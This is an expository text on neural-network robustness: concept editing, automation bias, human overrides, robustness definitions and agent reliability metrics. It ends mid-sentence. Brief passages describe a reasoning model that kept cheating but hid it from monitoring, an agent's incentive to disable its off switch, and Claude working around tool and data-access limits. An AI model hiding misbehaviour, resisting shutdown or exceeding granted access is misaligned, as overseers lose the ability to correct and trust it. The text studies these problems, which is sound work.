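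Training can make a model's explanations less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Rewarding explanations for looking good may therefore produce explanations that look good without being accurate. The same could happen to a network that analyses eye images if its designers chose heat maps by how much doctors liked them.

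## Correctability by humans as a criterion of robustness

A doctor who sees that the eye network has missed some bleeding needs a way to correct the result. The CVPR tutorial's remaining requirement is that people be able to intervene at the moment of decision. Intervenability is the degree to which a human's correction at that moment improves a network's output.

### Four kinds of correction

The word "correction" covers four different things that could happen in the invented clinic.

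| Correction | What someone does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding an output | A doctor refers a patient whom the network called healthy | This patient's result, but nothing in the network |
| Editing a concept | A doctor raises the network's estimate of bleeding, and the network recalculates | The network's answer for this patient |
| Changing the network | Engineers retrain it after doctors report errors | Answers for later patients |
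| Stopping the system | A manager switches it off after a run of odd results | The network gives no more answers |

Doctors can override any network, even one that answers at random, so being able to override a network is no evidence that it is good. Editing a concept helps only if the network's answer depends on that concept. Retraining can help other patients but comes too late for the one whose case revealed the error. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people chose concepts to remove from a network after the data had shifted. Removing those concepts worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than retraining.

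Prabhushankar and AlRegib define intervenability much more broadly, as "the amenability of neural network decisions to human interventions". They include interventions that test for causes, protect privacy, explain a decision or benchmark a network. This definition is too broad to serve as a standard, because it covers both blurring a test photograph, which should not change a good network's answer, and a doctor's correction, which should. In the 2024 version of the slides, Prabhushankar and AlRegib accept that there is "no single-best interventional strategy" and call choosing the right one an art.

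### Measuring intervenability

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a narrower definition that engineers can compute:

intervenability = average of (loss before the edit − loss after the edit)

The loss is a penalty for a poor prediction, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. The average covers both the test examples and the edits, which come from a stated strategy, such as setting three randomly chosen concepts to their true values. The result is positive if the edits help and negative if they do harm.

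The score therefore depends on the editor as well as the network. It also favors networks that start badly. If an edit raises the probability of the true class from 10% to 90%, the loss falls by 2.20. A network that goes from 90% to 99% is better both before and after the edit, but its loss falls by only 0.10. A buyer should ask for the loss after editing as well as the reduction.

### Correcting a network without built-in concepts

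A concept bottleneck gives doctors named estimates to edit, but most networks have none. Laguna and colleagues found a way to edit an ordinary network, using a small set of examples that people have labelled with concepts:

1. Probe: run the examples through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one of its middle layers produces. Train a simple function, called a probe, to estimate the concepts from them.
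2. Edit: when a doctor supplies concept values for a new image, search for activations that are close to the original ones but from which the probe reads the doctor's values.
3. Update: feed the new activations into the remaining layers to get a new answer.

The search in the second step minimises

λ · (mismatch between the probe's reading and the doctor's values) + (distance from the original activations)

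where a larger λ gives the doctor's values more weight.

Correcting a concept by editing activations can fail because a probe may find a concept that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose the middle layer produces two activations, 0 and 0.25, and the probe estimates bleeding as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which is 0.2. The smallest edit that raises the estimate to 1 changes the activations to 0.48 and 0.89. If the later layers use only 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second, which is −0.15 both before and after the edit, the network's answer stays the same.

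Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network's later layers to make its answers after editing as accurate as possible, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the network had to decide whether an image showed any abnormal finding. The concepts were 13 narrower labels taken from radiologists' reports, and a program made the edits.

| Network | AUROC before any edit | Effect of edits |
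|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.789 | No useful effect |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.765 | Smaller benefit than with fine-tuning |
| Bottleneck added after training | 0.801 | Slight benefit, none, or harm |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.808 | Largest benefit |

The concepts should nearly determine the answer. An X-ray that shows a fracture, for example, shows a finding. But telling the ordinary network about the fracture made little difference, so it evidently reached its answers in some other way.

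On animal photographs, by contrast, edits helped even without fine-tuning. On artificial data, edits to the fine-tuned network still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues cut the labelled set to 0.5% of its original size. Fine-tuning did not always improve the network's predictions before any edits. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC fell slightly, from 0.879 to 0.873.

### How insensitivity blocks a correction

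Suppose the last stage of the eye network computes the probability of disease from a single concept c, the network's estimate of bleeding. The patient has the disease (true label 1), but the network has set c to 0.2. A clinician looks at the photograph and raises c to 1. The table compares two possible last stages, where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts a score s into a probability.

| Last stage | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in loss |
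|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(4c − 2) | 23% | 88% | 1.463 | 0.127 | 1.336 |
| sigmoid(0.5c − 0.25) | 46% | 56% | 0.771 | 0.576 | 0.195 |

The same correct edit reduces the loss by about 1.34 with the steep stage and 0.20 with the flat one. Both stages switch from "healthy" to "diseased" when c passes 0.5, so the edit changes the label with either one. But if the clinic acts only on answers with at least 80% confidence, it acts on the corrected answer only with the steep stage.

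The flat stage is better by the standard of invariance. If noise moves the estimate of bleeding from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability of disease rises by 8 percentage points with the steep stage and by 1 with the flat one. The steep stage has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the flat stage has one of 0.125. An edit of 0.8 can therefore move the flat stage's probability by at most 0.8 × 0.125, or 10 percentage points, however sure the clinician is. A guarantee that changes in a concept have little effect on the output also applies to a clinician's corrections of that concept.

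The flat stage does protect patients from mistaken corrections. If the patient is healthy and the clinician wrongly raises c to 1, the loss rises by 1.86 with the steep stage and by 0.20 with the flat one. With the steep stage, raising c to 1 reduces the average loss only if more than about 58% of these edits are right. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* found the same pattern in trained networks: bottlenecks that gained more from correct edits also lost more from incorrect ones. How strongly a network should respond to corrections therefore depends on how reliable its users are.

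### When a network can be both stable and correctable

A network can be both stable and correctable if the two properties belong to different stages. Dim light changes the photograph that enters the first stage, but the clinician bypasses that stage by editing the concept directly. If the first stage is so stable that dimming moves the bleeding estimate by only 0.01, the steep last stage changes the probability by at most one point, while the clinician's edit still changes it by 65 points. Engineers should therefore build the invariance into the stage before the edit and keep the later stage responsive.

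They can also use the difference in size between noise and corrections. If the last stage rounds c to 0 or 1, noise that moves the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 has no effect, but an edit to 1 has its full effect. But a little noise can then flip an estimate close to 0.5.

Neither approach works if an attacker can also edit the concepts, because the network cannot distinguish the attacker's edits from the clinician's. The surrounding software has to check who is making the change. The clinic can then require the answer to stay the same under ordinary noise and to respond to edits by authorised staff.

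Noise can also undermine an authorised edit. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied networks that represent each concept by a list of numbers computed from the image. When someone marks a concept as present, the network switches to the list for "present" but still computes it from the noisy image, so the noise can affect the answer even after people have corrected every concept. In a simple bottleneck, an edit replaces the estimate with a fixed number, so once people have corrected all the concepts, accuracy is the same for clean and noisy images. But simple bottlenecks do badly when the set of concepts is incomplete. With only a quarter of the bird attributes, one was 56.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 74.4% for a network that used lists of numbers.

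Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues combine the two designs. Each concept has a fixed part and a part computed from the image, and the network multiplies the second part by 1 − H. The uncertainty H of the concept estimate ranges from 0 for certainty to 1 for a probability of 50%. At a probability of 99%, the part computed from the image keeps 92% of its weight, and at 70% it keeps 12%. This helps because noise tends to make concept estimates less certain, so the network relies less on a poor image.

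On noisy animal pictures with an incomplete list of concepts, this design was up to about 48% more accurate after edits than an earlier one. Without edits, the network was still not robust. On the incomplete bird task, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%. Edits can't help when the picture is so poor that the expert doesn't recognise the concept either.

The same paper proposes a useful minimum standard, called bounded intervenability. After people correct some of the concepts, the network should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those corrected concepts. If it is less accurate, the rest of the image is interfering with the correction. The new design usually met the standard under noise, but not on CIFAR-10.

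### What correct edits achieve

In most experiments on concept editing, a program replaces the network's estimates with the true values, which shows how much a perfect editor could achieve. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), edits based on the concepts labelled as present raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.74% to 87.06%. They fixed 41.08% of the errors but made 2.67% of the right answers wrong, which is about 750 errors fixed and 218 introduced per 10,000 pictures.

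The order of edits matters when a doctor has time for only one or two. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that an informed choice of which concepts to edit could reduce errors more than ten times as much as the usual approach with the same number of edits. Laguna and colleagues also got faster improvement by starting with the concepts the network was least certain about.

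Correcting only some of a network's concept estimates can make its predictions less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in some jointly trained bottlenecks dipped partway through a series of correct edits, and attributes this to leakage, the hidden information that concept estimates can carry. A doctor who has time to correct only two of five concepts could leave the network with a worse answer than it had at first.

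### Whether people make the right edits

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that the usual experiments assume a person who knows when to step in and is never wrong. They instead train networks to hand a concept to a person when the person is more likely to be right. The method requires knowing how accurate the person is. If the penalty for handing over is close to zero, the network hands over everything.

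Furby and colleagues tested 12 people with expertise in dermatology on ten pictures of skin conditions each. The network classified 70% of the pictures correctly. Seven participants made 93 edits to the network's concepts. These edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 changed the network's answer, and its accuracy did not improve. One likely reason is that the network weighted the concepts differently than the experts would have. Participants who made edits were 78.6% accurate in their own diagnoses, and the others were 78.0% accurate. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

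A much larger experiment found a benefit under some conditions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied 705 people. Participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a picture showed. Different groups saw no advice, the network's answer alone, its answer with six concepts, or its answer with six concepts they could edit. The network was right about eight of the ten items each person saw.

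| Help from the network | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The option to edit made almost no difference on average, partly because over a third of those who had it never used it. With sparrows, people who edited were 86% accurate, significantly better than people who saw only the answer. They may simply have been more diligent, although the same comparison showed no gain with emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing works best when the task is hard but the concepts are easy to see. People can see a striped chest in a picture, but they may disagree about whether an email conveys "time pressure".

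People also left most mistakes uncorrected. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts in the sparrow pictures and 22% in the emails, as well as 5% and 9% of the correct concepts, respectively. Simulations that assume every wrong concept gets corrected therefore greatly overstate how much correction a clinic can expect.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was deliberately wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps reflect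 both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) separates these effects by comparing people's judgments on the same cases before and after they saw wrong advice. In a study of art, accuracy on those cases fell from 51% to 34%. In dermatology, where participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience, it fell from 51% to 44%. Expertise may have limited the drop, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

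Liu also reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the advice dropped without warning from 80% to 20%. The share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then rose to 33% over the following five. If the eye network deteriorates after a camera change, its users may also take time to stop trusting it.

Telling people to be more sceptical is not a complete remedy. In the art study, those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

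Withholding doubtful answers can also cause mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, significantly less often than without AI. Hiding those predictions raised the figure to 55%, but clinicians then failed more often to treat patients who needed treatment. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If the eye network abstains, its screen should therefore show clearly that nobody has ruled out disease.

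Wrong advice seems to do more harm under time pressure, though not necessarily in more cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not raise that share, perhaps because the sample was too small to show an increase, but it drew people's answers closer to the wrong output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias also appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A clinic can change at least the interface and the accountability.

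### Whether overriding improves decisions

Overriding the network improves accuracy only if people fix more errors than they introduce. In the sparrow experiment, people who could edit concepts were right 60% of the time when the network was wrong and 89% when it was right. The network was wrong on 20 of every 100 pictures, so people corrected 12 of its errors but changed about 9 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 3.

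If the doctors in the invented clinic did the same, they would fix 24 of the network's 40 errors on the 800 clear photographs but spoil 84 right answers. On the 200 dim ones, they would fix 48 of its 80 errors and spoil 13 right answers. Overriding the network would therefore add 60 errors on the clear photographs and remove 35 on the dim ones. Eye specialists should do better than amateurs looking at sparrows, but the more accurate a network is, the fewer of its right answers people can change before they do more harm than good. The clinic would do best to have its doctors focus on the dim photographs.

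A randomized trial with pathologists fits this pattern. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with a network's help. Compared with their unassisted diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, so the help was worthwhile. But the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 cases where the network's prediction was wrong. In 81 of the other 94, they had also been wrong without the network, so automation bias was not the main problem. By these counts, the pathologists' final diagnoses were right about 91% of the time and the network's predictions about 98%, which means that accepting every prediction would have produced fewer errors on these cases.

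Research on public services is mostly discouraging as well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. In one child-welfare service, however, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

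Some people are also consistently better than others at overriding an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the relevant parts of information it did not have. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. A judge may also be right to override an algorithm because it is too strict. Early results from a randomized trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) suggest that an algorithm's recommendations to judges may have been harsher than necessary.

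A person has the strongest case for overriding the network when they have information that wasn't in its input. For example, a doctor may know that the lamp was broken when the photograph was taken, or that the patient lost some vision last week. A doctor has less reason to override the network if they only have the same photograph and less time to study it.

### Correctable networks and corrigible agents

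The eye network only turns photographs into results, so it can't stop a doctor from changing its answer. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as running programs, so it may be able to prevent a correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention, despite incentives to resist. Such an agent would let people shut it down, would not deceive them, and would keep safety measures working or at least report when they break. Any new system it built would also have to be corrigible.

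An agent can have an incentive to resist shutdown without being hostile. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone shuts it down first. With a 30% chance of shutdown, it can expect 7 points if it leaves the off switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. Its designers could give it as many points for being shut down as it would have expected from continuing. It would then gain nothing by disabling the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working. If they gave it more points than that, it would have a reason to provoke a shutdown. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

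Intervenability measures how much an edit reduces the loss, assuming the edit takes place, so it does not measure corrigibility. An agent could respond correctly to every edit and still try to stop people from making them. Another could accept every shutdown even though edits to its internal concepts had no effect on its behavior.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around limits on its tools and on access to data. These cases had minimal real-world impact.

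## Whether robustness is one property or several

A doctor who corrects the eye network's answer improves the clinic's results but does not change the network. Supporters of a wide definition count such corrections as part of robustness, along with explanations and warnings about doubtful answers. Opponents accept that these safeguards are valuable but regard them as separate properties.

### The argument for a wide definition

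The CVPR tutorial presents its three demands as the result of a "human-centric approach" to robustness but leaves out the steps in between. The following argument supplies them:

1. Robustness is acceptable behaviour under change.
2. In use, what has to behave acceptably is the human-machine system, meaning the network together with the people who check, override or act on its outputs.
3. Uncertainty estimates, explanations and corrections keep that system's behaviour acceptable when the network errs.
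4. They therefore belong to robustness.

### Acceptable behaviour under change

The statistician Peter Huber described robustness as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions". Fraunhofer HHI's *Robustness* (2019) calls this too narrow for deep learning, because engineers often don't know which assumptions they can make. The German research institute wrote the paper for discussion in a group on AI for health at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its working definition requires a system to avoid gross, unexpected errors under slight changes in its environment "or to at least handle them benignly", for example by alerting a human operator. The paper therefore lists uncertainty estimates among its tools for robustness. It also lists methods that show which parts of an input influenced an answer, since these can reveal that a network is relying on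 something a medical expert would ignore.

Under this definition, the eye network could be robust in the dim room without getting any more photographs right, as long as it alerted the staff. But a network that raised an alarm for every photograph would qualify too, so the definition needs a limit on alarms. How the network behaved before the change also matters. A network that is 60% accurate in any light performs unacceptably in the dim room, but the lighting isn't the cause.

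The best reason to count alarms as part of robustness comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) distinguishes known unknowns, which a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its model of the world leaves out. A clinic can list dim lighting as a modifier and test for it, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Someone listing the conditions for starting a car, for instance, will probably forget that there must be no potato in the tailpipe. A more complete model would also need much more training data. Every AI system therefore has to act on an incomplete model. Engineers can't test invariance to a change nobody has thought of, but the system may still be able to detect that something is unusual.

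Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be difficult, as Dietterich's own group found. They trained a network to recognise 54 groups of stream insects, but real samples also contained leaves, twigs and other species, and the network assigned each of these to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting low-confidence answers. When they set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, the network wrongly rejected over 20% of the familiar insects and wrongly accepted over 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

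### Judging the clinic instead of the network

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI have to be reliable as a combined system. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used face recognition to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. The software also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91% of all alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could still use such software reliably if officers checked every alarm. An officer who received the same alarms through a body camera, while confronting someone believed to be armed, would have no time to check them. The two uses could involve the same network with the same error rate, so we can't tell which use is acceptable by measuring the network alone.

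This argument is strong for anyone who deploys a network but applies less well elsewhere. A developer has to evaluate a network before knowing who will use it. In automated share trading, as Dietterich notes, people can't monitor each trade, so human checks add little at the moment of decision.

When people are part of the system, its robustness also depends on them. Dietterich's slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, define robust AI as a system that stays safe and successful despite problems that include operator errors and breakdowns in human teams. By that standard, a clinic that dismissed half its specialists could make its AI less robust without changing the software. Dietterich also wants AI systems to monitor staff for overconfidence and complacency, and to be able to halt operations. The CVPR tutorial calls only for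 people to be able to intervene in the network's decisions. These two powers could conflict if the software halted work that the staff wanted to continue.

### How much the safeguards help

The invented eye network makes 120 errors on 1,000 photographs. Suppose it flags 200 of them as doubtful, and these contain 75 of its errors. A specialist who gets 5% of photographs wrong then reviews the flagged ones and replaces the network's answers. The number of errors left is

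E − k + h · r

where E is the network's total errors, r is the number of photographs reviewed, k is the number of network errors among them, and h is the specialist's error rate. Here that is 120 − 75 + 0.05 × 200 = 55. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Photographs reviewed | Network errors among them | Specialist's errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
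| Informative flags, time for all 200 | 200 | 75 | 10 | 55 |
| Informative flags, time for 80 chosen at random | 80 | 30 | 4 | 94 |
| Uninformative flags, time for all 200 | 200 | 24 | 10 | 106 |

The network's own accuracy is 88% in every row. Review reduces errors only if the network's error rate on the reviewed photographs, k / r, is higher than the specialist's. With uninformative flags, the network's rate is 12%, so a specialist who was wrong 15% of the time would raise total errors from 120 to 126. If reviewers did only as well on the photographs picked out by informative flags as the participants who could edit concepts did in the sparrow experiment, about 89 errors would remain.

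The four-part definition can describe this benefit as it stands if the target is the accuracy of the clinic's final results. Suppose that with no dim photographs the network would make 50 errors and flag 100 photographs, 25 of them wrongly classified. Review would leave 30 errors. When a fifth of the photographs are dim, review leaves 55 errors, and the clinic's accuracy falls from 97% to 94.5%. That fall of 2.5 points is within the clinic's tolerance of 5, although the network's own accuracy falls by 7. If the specialist has time to review only 80 photographs in either case, the errors rise from 34 to 94, and the fall of 6 points exceeds the tolerance. Whether the clinic is robust to dim lighting therefore depends partly on its staffing.

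Uncertainty estimates can keep a clinic's results acceptable if they are informative and someone has time to act on them. The evidence for explanations and corrections is more mixed, because in several experiments they made people more trusting without making them more accurate.

### Whether a safeguard is part of robustness

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. The clinic could buy a light meter and send every dim photograph to the specialist. The network makes 80 of its errors on the 200 dim photographs, so 50 would remain, five fewer than with the network's own flags. The light meter would help keep the clinic's results acceptable, but it would be odd to call it a form of robustness. It is a means of making the clinic's accuracy robust, as are flags, explanations and corrections.

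If having uncertainty estimates counted as robustness, the network whose flags do no better than picking photographs at random would pass. Keeping the means separate from the property avoids this. A defender of the wide definition can reply that a warning, unlike a light meter's reading, is part of the network's output. That is a fair reason to include warnings in the behaviour that engineers test, but they still have to check whether the warnings remain informative when the light changes.

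The wide definition also leaves little difference between robustness and trustworthiness. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarises 380 papers and calls for people to have a much larger role in making AI robust. It also calls robustness "ill-defined", but treats it as one principle of trustworthy AI, and explainability and fairness as neighbouring fields. It describes research on three questions that connect explainability with robustness: whether explanations can help make a model more robust, whether explanations are themselves robust, and whether making a model robust affects how explainable it is. The last question makes little sense if explainability is part of robustness by definition.

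Other accounts treat robustness as one part of a broader property. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan treat robustness, the way people use a model, and the opacity of its workings as separate aspects of reliability. They also discuss computational reliabilism, a philosophical theory of when users are justified in trusting a model's outputs. Testing for robustness is one of its four safeguards, alongside formal validation, a record of successful use, and the judgement of experts.

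Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen proposed a longer list in 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI*. It covers how well a system does its main task, how transparent it is, how certain its data and models are, whether it is physical or virtual, how it communicates with users, and whether it can have obligations to them. They want a profile across all six instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Such a profile can include everything the CVPR tutorial requires while "robustness" still means stability under change.

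### Robustness and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness and uncertainty complementary and name three differences. An uncertainty estimate weights conditions by their likelihood, whereas a robustness claim gives equal weight to every condition in its domain. The estimate also covers all possible conditions, while the claim covers only those in its domain. Uncertainty comes in degrees, but a target either is or isn't robust.

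Suppose the clinic's lamp fails completely for one photograph in 1,000, and the eye network then does no better than a coin toss. The network isn't robust if the domain includes lamp failure, but the failure is irrelevant if the domain includes only clear and slightly dim light. An estimate of expected accuracy always includes the failure but barely changes, falling from 95% to about 94.96% if all the other photographs are clear.

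In practice, these differences are less sharp. Probabilistic robustness weights disturbances by likelihood, and researchers still call it robustness. An uncertainty estimate becomes a yes-or-no verdict once someone sets a threshold. A firmer difference, which Freiesleben and Grote also stress, is that robustness involves comparing a target before and after a change, whereas a network can be uncertain about a clear photograph when nothing has changed.

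They recommend robustness mainly for evaluating a model as a whole, and uncertainty for deciding how much to rely on a single prediction. A clinic needs a measure of robustness when it chooses a network and a measure of uncertainty when it interprets a patient's result.

### Networks that meet only one criterion

None of the four criteria implies any of the others. Each invented network below meets one and fails the rest.

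| Network | Accuracy, clear and dim | Stated confidence | Explanation | Effect of correcting a concept | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 93% | Always 99% | The same heat map every time | No concepts to correct | Stable accuracy |
| B | 95%, 60% | Low for most wrong answers, high for most right ones | The same heat map every time | No concepts to correct | Informative uncertainty |
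| C | 95%, 60% | Always 99% | Each pixel's exact contribution to the score | No concepts to correct | Faithful explanation |
| D | 95%, 60% | Always 99% | The same heat map every time | Fixes most wrong answers | Correctability |

Explanation and uncertainty are related but distinct. Network B has informative confidence but a useless explanation, and network C has the opposite. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2024) include the line "Explainability Research is Just Uncertainty Research" in tutorial slides that close with a set of jokes. There is some truth in the line, since pixel-deletion tests score an explanation by how much the network's confidence changes.

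Two properties that look different can be equivalent, as in an example from planning that Dietterich describes. A cautious planner can maximise the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, instead of its average reward. Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that the resulting plan is also the best one against an adversary who can make any course of events up to ten times as likely. Suppose a plan has ten equally likely outcomes, one worth 1 point and the others worth 5 each. The worst tenth averages 1 point. An adversary who can multiply a probability by ten can make the worst outcome certain, so the expected reward under attack is also 1 point. So planning for bad luck and planning for mistaken probabilities lead to the same plan. The four networks rule out a general equivalence of this kind between the criteria in the table.

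The wide definition is compatible with independence in this sense, because one concept can have several independent parts. A person's health, for example, includes both eyesight and blood pressure. But independence does mean that a single robustness score could hide a complete failure on one criterion, unless the criteria are correlated in real networks.

### Whether the criteria improve together

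To look for such connections, Robin Hesse and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the satellite study of the same name). Most of the qualities tended to improve together, and training on more data improved most of them. The main exceptions were model size and calibration. Adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with calibration, with robustness to image damage such as blur, or with robustness to new kinds of images such as sketches.

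Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of 11 to 24 models that differed in training or design. In the table, each robustness figure is the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model keeps when its inputs change. The first number is the average for standard models and the second is for the alternative.

| Alternative | Under attack | With image damage | On new kinds of images | Calibration error |
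|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| An improved, much longer training procedure | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
| B-cos design, meant to make models easier to interpret | 7% → 2% | 58% → 26% | 56% → 46% | 0.0033 → 0.0115 |
| Vision-language models | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the adversarial training row, only the gain under attack is significant at the 5% level. But the large differences are hard to reconcile with a single underlying property. The longer training procedure made models much more resistant to attack but nearly eliminated their resistance to ordinary damage. The models designed for interpretability did worse in every column. Hesse and colleagues didn't measure the quality of explanations, so the comparison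 can't show whether better explanations go with lower robustness.

The 326 models also provide evidence in the dispute over whether robustness reduces accuracy. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more robust to attack, which supports the view of Yang and colleagues. But adversarial training lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%, so a correlation across models doesn't predict how a particular training method will affect accuracy.

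Adversarial training can improve calibration in one setting and worsen it in another. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), training a small network, ResNet-18, against small L∞ attacks raised its calibration error from 2.9% to 3.9% on clean photographs but lowered it from 16.6% to 10.8% on damaged ones. Lower confidence probably explains both changes, since it helps on damaged photographs, where networks are often wrong, but can go too far on clean ones. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident than ordinary ones, but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

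Calibration and adversarial robustness are also connected within a single network. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that ordinary networks tended to be most overconfident about the inputs that were easiest to attack, although on ImageNet they were relatively well calibrated on the very easiest ones. A network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs seems to depend little on its adversarial robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, found that networks robust to L2 attacks were generally about as good at this as ordinary ones.

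Bad calibration can make a network look robust when it isn't. Many attacks use gradients to find a harmful change, and extreme confidence can make those gradients too small to follow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that temperature scaling alone made several overconfident networks significantly less robust to attack. Since temperature scaling doesn't change a network's answers, the networks must have been just as fragile before. Evaluators should therefore correct extreme miscalibration before measuring adversarial robustness.

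### Reliability in AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how several such properties develop in AI agents. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured more than average success. One dimension is robustness, and another is predictability, which covers an agent's confidence in its own work. They measured the four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

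| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs of a task |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | e^−v, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and other resources |
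| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC, comparing confidence in successes and failures |
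| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

Outcome consistency can differ between agents that have the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds at 80 out of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20 scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but users can learn which tasks to delegate only with the first agent.

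The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of its data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent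 had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The individual dimensions developed quite differently:

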